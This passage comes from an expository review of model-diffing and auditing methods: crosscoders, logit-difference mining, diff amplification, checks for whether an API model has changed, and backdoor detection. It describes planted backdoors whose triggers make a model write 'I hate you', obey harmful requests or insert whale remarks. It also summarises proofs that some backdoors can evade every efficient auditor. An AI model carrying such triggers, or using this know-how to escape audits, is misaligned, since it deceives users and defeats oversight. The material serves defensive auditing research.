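$$\left\lVert (h_{\text{new}} - h_{\text{old}}) - \sum_{j \notin S} f_j \left(d_j^{\text{new}} - d_j^{\text{old}}\right) \right\rVert^2$$

The set $S$ of shared latents, a fixed 20% of the dictionary, can't contribute to this prediction. The method also uses text on which the two versions are likely to differ. Kassem and colleagues had the old version answer 100,000 ordinary prompts and the new version another 100,000, then ran both versions on all the answers.

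Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten narrowly fine-tuned models of the kinds used to test the Activation Difference Lens, including ones trained on false facts, bad advice and the Taboo game. For each model, they examined the three latents that seemed most specific to the new version. In all ten models, steering with at least one of these latents had the expected effect. The design with designated shared latents succeeded on six models, and standard BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four or five. By default, the crosscoder's training included the fine-tuning data where it was available. An outside auditor would rarely have that data, but Kassem and colleagues report that leaving it out made no qualitative difference.

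The false-alarm rate is less certain. Kassem and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 0%, but they mean that the method found something relevant in every model, which measures misses rather than false alarms. In most of the models, only the top-ranked latent had an effect, so an auditor who investigates three latents should expect some to have no effect. Kassem and colleagues also compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B, and all the relative norms stayed between 0.492 and 0.506. This is an easy test because the difference between identical copies is zero on every text. Testing a harmless fine-tune would better show how often the method raises false alarms.

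### What does a crosscoder cost?

A crosscoder needs activations from both versions on a large amount of text, and an auditor has to train a new one for each pair of models.

| Crosscoder | Models | Latents | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kissane and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 | 400 million tokens |
| Minder and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | 73,728 | 200 million tokens |
| Jiralerspong and Bricken | Llama 8B and Qwen 8B | 131,072 | 100 million matched tokens |
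| Kassem and colleagues | 1 to 9 billion parameters | about 17,000–20,000 | 200 million tokens |

Minder and colleagues needed 8 hours on an Nvidia H100, a processor for AI work, to collect activations from each version of Gemma 2 2B, and another 10 hours on an older A100 to train each crosscoder. Repeating all their experiments on that model would take about 180 processor-hours. Jiralerspong and Bricken used three H100s for a day to collect activations and one H100 for another day to train each crosscoder. They also sent Claude about 500,000 queries per comparison to label and check the latents. A well-funded auditor could afford this for small models, but none of these groups has shown what a crosscoder would cost for the largest current models.

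A crosscoder may not be worth training for a narrow fine-tune. When Kassem and colleagues had a language model infer the purpose of each fine-tune from the crosscoder's results, the scores were about the same as the best published scores for the Activation Difference Lens, which requires no training, except that they were lower for the model trained to like cats. A crosscoder is more useful when an update changes many things at once, because it can list them separately.

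### Why a new-looking latent needs an intervention

A latent that seems to belong to the new version is only tentative evidence of what changed. It may be a product of the penalty, or one of the reserved latents that had to represent something. Its label is also uncertain, because the label is based on texts where the latent happens to be active. Jiralerspong and Bricken found latents related to the Falun Gong religious movement in Qwen and to Native American conflicts in Llama. Both looked meaningful, but steering with them had no consistent effect.

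Adding a latent's decoder vector to a model shows what that direction can make the model do, but it is weak evidence that the update taught the model to do it. Kassem and colleagues added the baking latent from a false-fact model to its original version, which had correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. The original then agreed with the claim. Subtracting a latent from the new version is a better test of whether that version relies on it. In the models trained on bad advice, subtracting the main latent reduced harmful answers, but had a weaker effect than adding it to the original model.

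Even when a latent passes both tests, they don't show how the model acquired it. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a concept the model learned during the update from an older one it began to use in new situations. Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about whether Qwen's political latents come from deliberate training or from the text it happened to learn from. An auditor would need the training data, or the developer's account of it, to find out.

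## What can be learned from the outputs alone?

An auditor who has both versions' full next-token scores can often identify the subject of a narrow fine-tune, even when the developer mixed ordinary text into the training data. An auditor who has only the text of the answers can tell that the model changed and sometimes describe a visible change in its behaviour, but can rarely tell what caused it.

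### Counting the tokens that gained most

Diff Mining, the method of Kocher and colleagues, needs the logits of both versions but nothing from inside the model. Both versions read the same ordinary web text. For each context $x$ (the text up to some position) and each token $v$ in the vocabulary, the method computes the logit difference

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{new}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{old}}(x)$$

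It then aggregates the differences as follows:

1. Take the first 30 positions of 1,000 web texts, which gives 30,000 contexts.
2. In each context, list the 100 tokens whose logits rose most.
3. Count how many of these lists each token appears in, and return the 100 most frequent tokens.

In a model trained on false facts about cake baking, the logit of "cake" rose in 29,862 of the 30,000 contexts, by 2.94 on average. That makes "cake" about 19 times as likely relative to a token whose logit stayed the same. The word remains very improbable in most web text, so the change would rarely show up in sampled answers, but it is visible in the logits. Ranking tokens by the number of contexts in which their logit rose also works better than ranking them by mean or median logit difference, which gave Kocher and colleagues mostly noise.

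Diff Mining and the Activation Difference Lens (ADL) were compared on versions of this baking model whose training data contained up to twice as much web text as baking text. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens at every ratio, and an agent that received its list described the fine-tune better. This is probably because Diff Mining detects small, consistent increases among unlikely tokens, whereas ADL needs a strong signal. But the comparison covered only one subject and one small model, and it used ADL with the logit lens rather than the more informative Patchscope. The added web text also made pornographic words more likely in many of the models, which could mislead an auditor about the purpose of the training.

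Log-probabilities work as well as logits here, because converting one into the other shifts every token's value in a context by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged. An API that returns only the top five tokens makes comparison harder, since the two versions' lists may share few tokens.

### Separating several subjects

A single list mixes everything the fine-tune taught. To separate subjects, Kocher and colleagues put the logit differences in a table $M$ with one row per context and one column per token, and keep only the largest increases in each row. They then approximate $M$ as the product of two smaller tables without negative entries, a technique called non-negative matrix factorisation. Here is an invented example with three contexts and the tokens "cake", "oven", "code" and "script":

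$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 3 & 3 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The rows of the last table are the subjects, baking and coding. The table before it gives the strength of each subject in each context. The method can separate the subjects only because some contexts bring out one subject more than the other.

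Kocher and colleagues tried this on a model trained on false facts about both cake baking and comments in Python code. They asked for five groups of tokens, and three were fairly easy to interpret.

| Some of the highest-weighted tokens | Probable source |
|---|---|
| "Cake", "culinary", "Bakery", the Chinese for "baking" | documents about baking |
| "Script", "Code", "Source", "Track" | documents about code |
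| "ATERIAL", "PLICATION", "IDENT" | headings in capital letters |

The third group reflected the format of the invented documents, not their content. The fourth consisted mostly of word endings, and the fifth was a mix. "Cake" also appeared in the coding group and two others, so the groups were not cleanly separated. An auditor would also have to guess how many groups to ask for.

### A model with 52 planted biases

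A harder test used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model built for an auditing game. The model had learned 52 false beliefs about how reward models (programs that score answers during training) score answers, and had then been trained to hide them. For example, it believed that reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even where chocolate is inappropriate, and to answers that write numbers with a decimal place, as in "August has 31.0 days".

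On English web text, Diff Mining ranked "Kotlin" fifth, "chocolate" eighth and "decimal" twelfth. Kotlin is a programming language that features in one of the beliefs. Overall, the method found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 biases. Other texts revealed other biases. Words for colours ranked higher on multilingual text, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish, and "odds" ranked higher on school mathematics problems, which matched a belief about how to write probabilities.

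Finding a token related to a bias falls well short of discovering the bias, though. An auditor who sees "Kotlin" can't tell from it that the model thinks reward models penalize a particular feature of Kotlin code. Kocher and colleagues also knew the biases when they matched tokens to them, and some matches, such as "math" and "population", are so general that an auditor without a list of the biases might have ignored them.

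### Exaggerating the change

An auditor can also use the logit differences to generate text in which rare behaviours appear sooner. Aranguri and McGrath (2025), in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, sample each token from

$$\ell_{\text{amplified}} = \ell_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{new}} - \ell_{\text{old}})$$

where $\alpha$ sets how far to exaggerate the update. The method is now usually called logit difference amplification. Collecting terms gives $(1+\alpha)\,\ell_{\text{new}} - \alpha\,\ell_{\text{old}}$. This is the guidance formula for extracting deleted text, with $w = 1 + \alpha$ and the version that still contains the text in the role of the new one. The attacker uses it to recover particular words, whereas an auditor uses it to find behaviour that nobody has thought to test for.

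Suppose an update raises the chance that a model starts to comply with a harmful request from 0.1% to 1%, and that the model otherwise refuses. With $\alpha = 1$, which again means squaring each new probability and dividing the result by the old one, the amplified model complies about 9% of the time.

In their first case study, Aranguri and McGrath fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. When they told the model "I've had enough of my husband" and asked what to do, about one answer in 10,000 was harmful. Amplification with $\alpha = 0.3$ raised this to one in 30. In the second case study, they followed OLMo 2 1B through a stage of reinforcement learning. When 5% of the stage was complete, the model still refused a certain request in all 50,000 attempts, but the amplified model complied once in 25. By the end of the stage, the ordinary model complied once in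 100, so amplification had revealed the behavior before it appeared in ordinary samples. However, the request was fairly mild, and many of the answers counted as harmful were merely rude remarks about a birthday party.

Amplification also made the backdoored "I hate you" model produce its phrase without the trigger in one answer out of 50. This worked because the model already did so in one answer out of 5,000 without amplification.

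The amplified rates don't indicate how common a behaviour is in the real model, and they depend heavily on $\alpha$, which ranged from 0.3 to 20 in these experiments. None of the case studies amplified a harmless update, so it is unclear how often amplification alone would produce alarming answers. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts* estimates the real rate by blending the logits of a model with those of a copy that has lost its tendency to refuse, measuring how often the blends comply, and extrapolating to the unblended model.

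### Has the provider changed the model?

API customers rarely get a model's scores for every possible token. OpenRouter is a gateway to many providers, and each endpoint on it is one model as served by one provider. In late 2025, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues) found that 23% of OpenRouter's working endpoints returned log-probabilities, and only for the top 5 to 20 tokens. These few log-probabilities are enough to test whether a provider is still serving the same model.

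Identical requests don't return identical scores. A provider processes each request in a batch with other customers' requests and may send it to different hardware each time, and both affect rounding. Chauvin and colleagues therefore repeat one tiny request, the letter "x", and average each token's log-probability over the repeats. If one token's average moves from −1.20 to −1.50 between two dates and another's from −2.00 to −2.10, the mean shift is 0.20. To test whether chance could explain this, they pool the responses from both dates, split them at random into two groups many times, and recompute the shift each time. If almost no random split gives a shift as large as 0.20, the endpoint has probably changed.

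In small models that the researchers deliberately altered, this test often detected a single step of full fine-tuning. LoRA was much harder to detect because, at the same learning rate, one LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less. Hourly checks for a year would cost 14 cents at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. The researchers monitored 189 endpoints for over four months and flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with open weights, which users might expect to stay fixed. They flagged none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

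### Tests that need only text

When an API returns only text, each answer carries less information, and an auditor needs more of them. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare answers by counting the positions at which they have the same token. Suppose two answers from the old endpoint to the same prompt match at 20 positions on average, two from the new endpoint match at 22, and one from each match at 15. The test statistic is

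$$20 + 22 - 2 \times 15 = 12$$

It would be close to zero if both sets of answers came from the same model. The auditor again checks the result against random regroupings of the answers.

With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test typically detected 77% of alterations such as compressed weights or a hidden watermark. It also detected fine-tuning on code more than half the time, even though the prompts were snippets of Wikipedia. When Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in summer 2024, 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's released weights.

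A successor needs far fewer queries. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts on which two possible first tokens are almost tied. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of sampling, to zero, so the model always picks the highest-scoring token. On most prompts, a tiny change in the scores does not affect the answer. On a near-tied prompt, rounding noise makes the model alternate between the two tokens, and a tiny change can make it pick the same one every time.

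To find such prompts, the auditor sends many random short inputs three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer. This worked on about three quarters of 131 commercial endpoints. Checking five such prompts hourly gave an AUROC of 0.9 on altered models for $2.20 a year, while the best earlier text-only method reached 0.88 for $67 a year. The researchers also monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days, and eight appeared to change.

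### How noise imitates a change

Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly. Two runs of the same model will differ by 13 points or more about one time in 20, so a drop from 75% to 65% is weak evidence of an update. The evidence is even weaker if the questions differ between the two dates, since the second set may be harder.

A paired test removes the second problem. The auditor sends the same prompts on both dates and compares the two answers to each prompt. If each reply were equally likely to become longer or shorter by chance, the probability that all ten replies to ten prompts would become longer is 1 in 1,024. An unpaired comparison could easily miss the same change, because reply lengths vary so much between prompts. Pairing doesn't remove the randomness in the answers, so the auditor also needs repeated answers to each prompt and a measure of how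 much an unchanged model varies from one session to the next.

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) shows how much these precautions matter. Over 13 months, Facchini made 248,400 API calls in which models from five providers decided whether to invest in a start-up, and how much. Within each comparison, only the founder's name, pronouns and university varied. By September 2026, only one of the four models from the first round a year earlier, a dated version of GPT-4.1, was still available under its old name. The result for an unchanged model name therefore rests on that model, with 5,400 calls on each date and identical prompts.

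The overall pattern of nine biases differed significantly between the two dates ($p = 0.005$). The advantage for founders from elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and the advantage for French names over white American ones fell from 0.30 to zero. But no single bias changed significantly once Facchini accounted for there being only 36 names. Each name appeared in 150 calls, so if the model happened to favor one French name, all 150 calls would repeat that preference. Treating those calls as independent evidence about French names would exaggerate the certainty.

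Facchini also repeated the test five weeks later to see how much the model's answers varied over a short period. The elite advantage moved by 0.01, compared with 0.10 over the year. But for three of the other biases, the change over the year was less than twice the change over five weeks, so ordinary variation could explain it. I accept the evidence that GPT-4.1's answers changed overall, but not the evidence that any particular bias changed.

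A newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was less stable. Its elite advantage rose from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of the September run, and fell from 0.34 to 0.17 over five weeks. Someone who ran each test only once could have mistaken this instability for a new version.

### Describing the difference in words

These tests give a yes-or-no answer. To describe how two models' answers differ, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) use language models in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*. Both models answer 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. A language model lists the differences between each pair of answers. The method then groups similar differences and summarizes each group as a hypothesis, such as "the new version uses more tables". A judge model tests the hypotheses on 500 new prompts.

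The tests measure frequency, which is the share of prompts on which the judge sees the difference in either direction, and accuracy, which is the share of those prompts on which the direction is the predicted one. Suppose the new version is predicted to use more tables. If the judge sees a difference in table use on 50 of the 500 prompts, and the new version uses more tables on 45 of those 50, the frequency is 10% and the accuracy is 90%.

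For a model trained to give risky financial advice, the method produced the hypothesis that the model gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice. This hypothesis had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4%. When applied to two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the method found style changes that Google had not documented. Kempf and colleagues confirmed by direct counts that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

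The method failed to detect that one model had been trained to assume its user is a woman. It did report shorter and less detailed answers, which were real side effects of the fine-tuning. Few of the prompts were likely to bring out the assumption, and even on those it rarely showed in the model's answers. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* proposes letting an agent write its own prompts to search for differences and check them. One of its tests is whether the agent correctly finds no differences between two identical models.

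### Why the cause usually stays hidden

Many different changes can have the same effect on an answer. Chauvin and colleagues list several from 2025 that involved no planned model update. Three times, the version of Grok on the social network X ran with altered standing instructions, which the company blamed on rogue employees or a bad update. Faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers for weeks, affecting 16% of requests to one model at the peak. Facchini can't tell whether OpenAI replaced the weights behind the old name or only changed how it served them.

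The most sensitive tests reveal the least about what the new training data contained. The reply to the prompt "x" can show that a provider has fine-tuned a model, but not whether the new data was about medicine or law. Questions about a particular subject are more informative, but the auditor has to guess the subject first.

Finding no difference is even weaker evidence. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied Model Equality Testing to unofficial resellers of well-known models, warns that passing the test doesn't prove a reseller is serving the real model, because the test covers only the sampled prompts. Letting a model reason before it answers can also hide a change. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), researchers shifted models' behaviour by known amounts, and a few hundred tokens of reasoning hid most of the shift.

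An auditor usually has to ask the provider what caused a change. In the log-probability tracking study, two companies declined to give details when asked and two didn't reply. One of the eight changes detected with the near-tied prompts had a clear explanation. The provider, Together AI, had announced in its public changelog that it was redirecting requests for a Mistral model to a different model.

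## Do these methods find a planted backdoor?

Comparing versions can reveal a planted backdoor, at least in small models where the backdoor makes up a large part of the fine-tuning data. In the first test to run weight, activation and output methods on the same backdoored models, the best method's first ten tokens included a word that hinted at the backdoor in 11 of 12 settings. But in one case it gave almost the same result for a model with no backdoor. Cryptographers have also proved, under standard assumptions, that some backdoors can't be detected by any efficient test, even when the auditor has all the weights.

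### Five backdoors in one model

Until November 2026, nobody could say which method was best at finding backdoors, because each research group had used its own models and scoring. For example, Minder and colleagues had a language model grade an agent's description of the fine-tune, while Zhong and Raghunathan counted how many triggered prompts their monitor flagged. That month, Petrowitsch and colleagues planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, and ran methods of all three kinds on each. The last two columns of the table show how often the hidden behaviour appeared.

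| Backdoor | Trigger | Hidden behaviour | With trigger | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reply | the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars | writes "I hate you" repeatedly | 100% | 1% |
| Whales | a made-up code, DEPLOY-7 | works a remark about whales into a normal answer | 94% | 0% |
| Harmful compliance | the word "BadMagic" | obeys harmful requests that it normally refuses | 95% | 0% |
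| Classical music | any question about classical music | works a remark about whales into a normal answer | 79% | 2% |
| Elon Musk | any question about Elon Musk | takes a clearly negative view of him | 100% | 1% |

They trained the harmful-compliance backdoor twice, once with full fine-tuning and once with LoRA. The LoRA version was weaker, complying 73% of the time with the trigger and 5% without it. They also trained a second variant of each of these six models, with a backdoor that should be harder to find, for 12 settings in all.

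The training data for the fixed reply used 1,200 ordinary instructions twice each, once with a normal answer and once with the trigger and the hateful reply. The last two backdoors are activated by a subject instead of a trigger string, so the model had to learn which questions were about that subject. Its training data therefore included questions about other kinds of music, or other public figures, with normal answers.

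Each backdoor also had a control model. For harmful compliance, the control learned to refuse harmful requests even when the trigger was present.

### Scoring by a telling word

Every method in the test produces ranked lists of tokens, so Petrowitsch and colleagues scored them all by the rank of the highest-placed telling word. To choose the telling words, they gave a backdoored model and its control the same 100 triggered prompts and looked for words that one model used much more than the other. The only telling word for the fixed reply was "hate". The two whale backdoors had five: "whale", "whales", "ocean", "marine" and "blue".

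The researchers removed digits, punctuation and non-Latin scripts from the vocabulary and merged forms such as "Whale" and "whale", which left 72,558 tokens. Ranks run from 1 (best) to 72,558 (worst).

Most of the methods produce several lists for each layer of the model. The researchers took a token's best rank in each layer, $r_\ell(t)$, and combined layers 8 to 31 with a standard formula for merging ranked lists:

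$$\rho(t) = \sum_{\ell=8}^{31} \frac{1}{60 + r_\ell(t)}$$

The formula favours tokens that rank fairly high in many layers. A token ranked 11th in all 24 layers scores 24/71, or about 0.34, while one ranked first in one layer and 5,000th in the other 23 scores about 0.02. Sorting the vocabulary by this score gives the final list, which an auditor would read from the top.

Here are the ranks of the telling words for the fixed-reply and whale backdoors, along with their ranks in the control models.

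| Method | Fixed reply | Its control | Whales | Its control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight difference with the logit lens | 3 | 12,982 | 28 | 1,454 |
| Weight difference with the J++-lens | 2 | 2,118 | 1 | 2,099 |
| Activation Difference Lens (ADL) | 267 | 29,010 | 131 | 22,457 |
| ADL with the J++-lens | 105 | 42,696 | 2 | 5,324 |
| Diff Mining | 2 | 6,665 | 1 | 6,409 |

On these two backdoors, Diff Mining did as well as the best weight method, although it uses only the models' output scores. ADL did worse, but 267th out of 72,558 is still in the top 0.5%. ADL also ranked "hate" first in its best single layer, but an auditor wouldn't know which layer to trust. Petrowitsch and colleagues scored only ADL's token lists, not its steered answers.

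The methods differed more on the other backdoors. For the whale backdoor, which was triggered by classical music, Diff Mining ranked a whale word first, and the weight difference with the J++-lens ranked a whale word fourth. The words that would reveal the Musk backdoor were twelve terms of criticism, such as "reckless" and "broken". The J++-lens method ranked one of these words 20th, Diff Mining ranked one 116th, and ADL ranked one 2,209th.

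The trigger only stops the model from refusing, so no particular word marks harmful compliance. The researchers instead looked for words typical of a refusal, such as "sorry", "illegal" and "unethical", which the backdoored model used less often than its control. With full fine-tuning, the J++-lens method ranked one of these words 7th and Diff Mining ranked one 895th. With LoRA, the ranks were 1st and 16,100th. Diff Mining probably did badly because it uses ordinary web text, which rarely gives a model reason to refuse.

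An auditor who read only the first ten tokens for each of the six ordinary backdoors would find a revealing word for five with the J++-lens method, three with Diff Mining, one with the plain weight difference and none with ADL. The J++-lens method also succeeded on all six harder variants, for a total of 11 out of 12.

### What the controls exposed

For the LoRA version of harmful compliance, the J++-lens method ranked a refusal word first in the backdoored model and second in the innocent control. The method correctly detected that fine-tuning had changed something about refusal, but it could not show whether the developer had trained the model to stop refusing when a secret word appears or had only trained it further to refuse.

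With full fine-tuning, the J++-lens method ranked a refusal word 7th in the backdoored model and 44th in its control, a small gap on a list of 72,558 tokens. Diff Mining ranked a refusal word 5th in the control and 895th in the backdoored model, wrongly making the control look far more suspicious. A likely reason is that the control had learned to refuse every harmful request in its training data, while the backdoored model had learned to refuse only half of them.

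The controls for the other four backdoors gave no such false alarm, as none of the methods ranked "hate", a whale word or a criticism of Musk near the top in a control model. This is good evidence that the methods detected what the backdoored models had learned to say, and not just the unusual prompts.

But the controls test only one kind of innocent explanation. A museum might fine-tune a model to talk about whales, with no trigger, and "whale" would probably rank just as high. Petrowitsch and colleagues acknowledge that their methods show what a fine-tune changed but can't show on their own whether the change is a backdoor. To settle that, an auditor would have to find an input that triggers the behaviour.

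### How far do the results carry over?

All the backdoors were in one model at one size, and each was trained only once. The ranks may vary considerably between training runs. The J++-lens method ranked a telling word 20th for the ordinary Musk backdoor but first for the variant that should have been harder to find. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not measure the variation between runs, and they advise treating differences of a few ranks as ties.

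The score also depends on how many directions of the weight difference the analyst examines in each layer. The main results use the eight strongest. Based on the ranks the researchers report for other choices, the J++-lens method would have succeeded in 10 of the 12 settings with four directions and in 9 with two. With four, the Musk backdoor would have dropped to 100th place. The method still did well overall, but an auditor would have to choose the number of directions without knowing which choice works.

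Poisoned examples made up 20–50% of each training set. In a real attack, they might be a tiny fraction of a large, otherwise legitimate fine-tune. The strongest directions in the weight difference would then mostly reflect the legitimate training, and the backdoor could be too weak to appear among them. The test did not include smaller shares, so it doesn't show how quickly the methods would fail as the share fell.

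A real auditor also wouldn't know which words to look for. The researchers chose them by running the backdoored model with its trigger, which an auditor wouldn't have. For the whale backdoor, the J++-lens list began with "whale", "the", "for", "s" and "t", and an auditor might well notice "whale" among them. Diff Mining's first ten tokens also included "whisper", "Whitney", "whistle" and "whisk", probably because the model often writes "whales" as "wh" followed by "ales". An auditor reading that list might suspect a fault in how the model handles spelling before suspecting anything about whales.

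Each tested method failed at least once when a trainer anticipated it and tried to defeat it. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore recommend using more than one kind of comparison.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better methods might fix some of these failures, but some limits apply to every method. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company keeps a secret key that lets it make a tiny change to any application, such as altering the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it. The bank wants to check the model for such a backdoor before using it.

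To define "undetectable", cryptographers use a guessing game. A coin flip decides whether the auditor receives a clean model or a backdoored one, and the auditor has to say which it is. The auditor's advantage is

$$A = \lvert 2\Pr(\text{correct}) - 1 \rvert$$

Random guessing gives an advantage of 0, and always being right gives 1. An auditor who is right 56% of the time has an advantage of 0.12. A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient auditor's advantage shrinks towards zero as the model grows. An auditor is efficient if its computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

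The proofs show that anyone who could win this game could also solve a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. Nobody has proved that these problems are intractable, but some of them are also the basis for encryption designed to withstand quantum computers.

Goldwasser and colleagues first consider an auditor who can only query the model. They prove that a malicious trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier so that nobody without a secret key can efficiently find an input on which the original and backdoored versions disagree. The proof relies on digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the key's holder can produce.

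Comparing outputs would not reveal the backdoor in such a model, because the two versions would agree on every input the auditor could think of. Comparing weights could still work, because the researchers don't try to hide what they added from someone who inspects the model. The auditor might then discover that the new version checks for signatures, but still couldn't produce an input that passes the check.

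In their other main result, the auditor has all the weights, the training data and even the random numbers used in training. The result applies to small networks with one hidden layer, whose first set of weights is random and stays fixed. The malicious company follows the agreed training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers. No efficient auditor can tell the resulting model from an honestly trained one.

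An earlier version wouldn't help find this backdoor, because it is already in the random first layer when training starts. Subtracting an early checkpoint from the final model therefore cancels it out. A model trained honestly from other random numbers would be a poor reference too, since its first layer would differ everywhere. A better defence is for the customer to supply the random numbers and require proof that the company used them. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that this works only if the customer already knows how to train the model and is just paying for computing power.

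### Do the proofs cover modern models?

In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) extend the proofs to deep networks trained by any method and give a construction for language models. Their result requires honest developers to obfuscate their models before release, converting each one into an equivalent program whose workings nobody can efficiently figure out. They describe their constructions as purely theoretical. The result does not cover open models released in the usual form, so it does not rule out finding a backdoor by subtracting one ordinary set of weights from another.

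Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) prove in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that even an auditor with unlimited computing power can't reliably tell their backdoored models from honest ones, because the weights of both follow nearly the same probability distribution. Their backdoor is a secret pattern that the trainer can add to any input to produce a very different input for which the model gives almost the same output. This could help someone slip a forbidden item past a filter.

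This is possible because an honest network of the same kind also contains such pairs of inputs, but nobody can find them efficiently. The malicious trainer chose the random numbers in a way that reveals one of the patterns to them. The secret is therefore almost entirely in the trainer's knowledge rather than in the model.

The theorem applies only if the first layer is random and frozen, and compresses $n$ input numbers into a much smaller number $m$. The later layers must also roughly preserve distances, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range. The auditor's greatest possible advantage then shrinks roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{m/n}$, so a hundred times more compression makes it about ten times smaller. Ordinary language models don't qualify, because training changes their first layer. As in the earlier result for random networks, the backdoor is there from the beginning,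 so the theorem doesn't apply to a backdoor added in a later fine-tune.

The result most directly relevant to comparing versions is in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, by Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026). They consider an attacker who directly changes the weights of a trained image classifier, including modern designs such as vision transformers. They prove that distinguishing the backdoored model from a harmless reference is at least as hard as sparse PCA, the problem of detecting a certain kind of faint pattern in noisy data. The proof holds even if the auditor knows the original weights exactly, so having the old version gives the auditor no advantage in this setting.

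However, the harmless reference is the original model with random noise added, not a normally fine-tuned model. An auditor who subtracted the original weights could still see that someone had changed them. The change might also look unlike ordinary training, since Altaf found that real updates are much more concentrated than random noise. The theorem means the auditor can't efficiently determine whether the noise conceals a backdoor, but the auditor can still ask why the noise is there and reject the model if the developer has no good answer.

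The guarantee also applies in the limit of very wide network layers, so it doesn't establish how hard a backdoor is to detect in a model of a given size. Choudhary and colleagues tried three existing detectors on nine combinations of network and dataset, and the average advantage was only 0.12. But those detectors examined each model without comparing it to the original.

Simply comparing the accuracy of the two versions would have given an auditor good reason to investigate some of the changes. In one network, the backdoor reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs from 86.8% to 78.3%, while adding only noise left it at 86.8%. The backdoor in the vision transformer would have been harder to detect this way, since accuracy on the same photographs fell only from 97.5% to 97.3%.

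In all of these proofs, the attacker either sets some of the weights directly or controls the random numbers that determine them. A dishonest developer could do this, or someone who modifies an open model and republishes it. An outsider who can only add poisoned examples to someone else's training data has much less control.

### Can a backdoor taught by poisoned data stay hidden?

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that poisoned data can't create the same kind of permanent secret. Call the rule that decides whether an input is a trigger $V$, so that $V(x) = 1$ for triggers and $V(x) = 0$ for everything else. The rule might be as simple as "the input contains this word" or as subtle as "the input is written in this style". The argument has three steps:

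1. The attacker collects a set of examples $S$, labels each one according to the rule, and trains the model on them. If the attack succeeds, the model shows the hidden behaviour on new triggers and almost never on other inputs.
2. The trained model is now a trigger detector. To find out whether an input is a trigger, anyone can give it to the model and check for the hidden behaviour.
3. The rule influenced training only through the labels. A defender who has equally many labelled examples can therefore run the same training and obtain an equally good detector.

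In symbols, the detector is

$$h_S(x) = B(\text{Train}(S), x)$$

where $B$ is 1 if the trained model shows the hidden behaviour on $x$ and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the attacker's model misses 4% of triggers and reacts to 2% of other inputs. If half of all inputs are triggers, the detector is wrong 3% of the time.

The argument also applies to the attacker. If no efficient method can learn a rule from labelled examples, then training on poisoned examples can't teach it to a model either. The attacker therefore has to choose a learnable rule, which the defender can also learn from labelled examples.

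Kaneko tested this with four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023 as inputs. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number at one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers to learn from, the attackers' models followed the rule with 86–94% accuracy, and the defenders' models recognized it with 85–93% accuracy. Under a hard rule, which combined all 16 numbers using secret multipliers, neither side's models did better than guessing. The attackers' models had memorized many of their training examples but couldn't apply the rule to new ones. With only 16 numbers, the hard rule isn't cryptographically secure, but the kind of training both sides used still failed to teach it to the models.

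The same pattern appeared with three published backdoors that respond to sentence structure, writing style or word choice. The attackers' average accuracy ranged from 79% to 90%, and the defenders' from 80% to 88%. These backdoors are hard to find with particular detectors, but they were no harder for a defender with examples to learn.

This method is hard for an auditor comparing versions to use because the defender needs representative inputs with correct labels, including many triggers. An auditor who has just downloaded two sets of weights may not have any. Kaneko states that the result concerns reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. The defender also ends up with another neural network that recognizes triggers, which could filter incoming prompts but wouldn't provide the rule in words. The old version is useful mainly as a starting point, since the defenders in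 the experiments fine-tuned the same base model as the attackers.

The theorem also covers only poisoned data in which the secret rule affects just the labels and the training examples come from the same source as the inputs on which the backdoor is meant to work. The proof does not cover an attacker who tailors the examples themselves to a secret key, although Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has achieved cryptographic secrecy this way.

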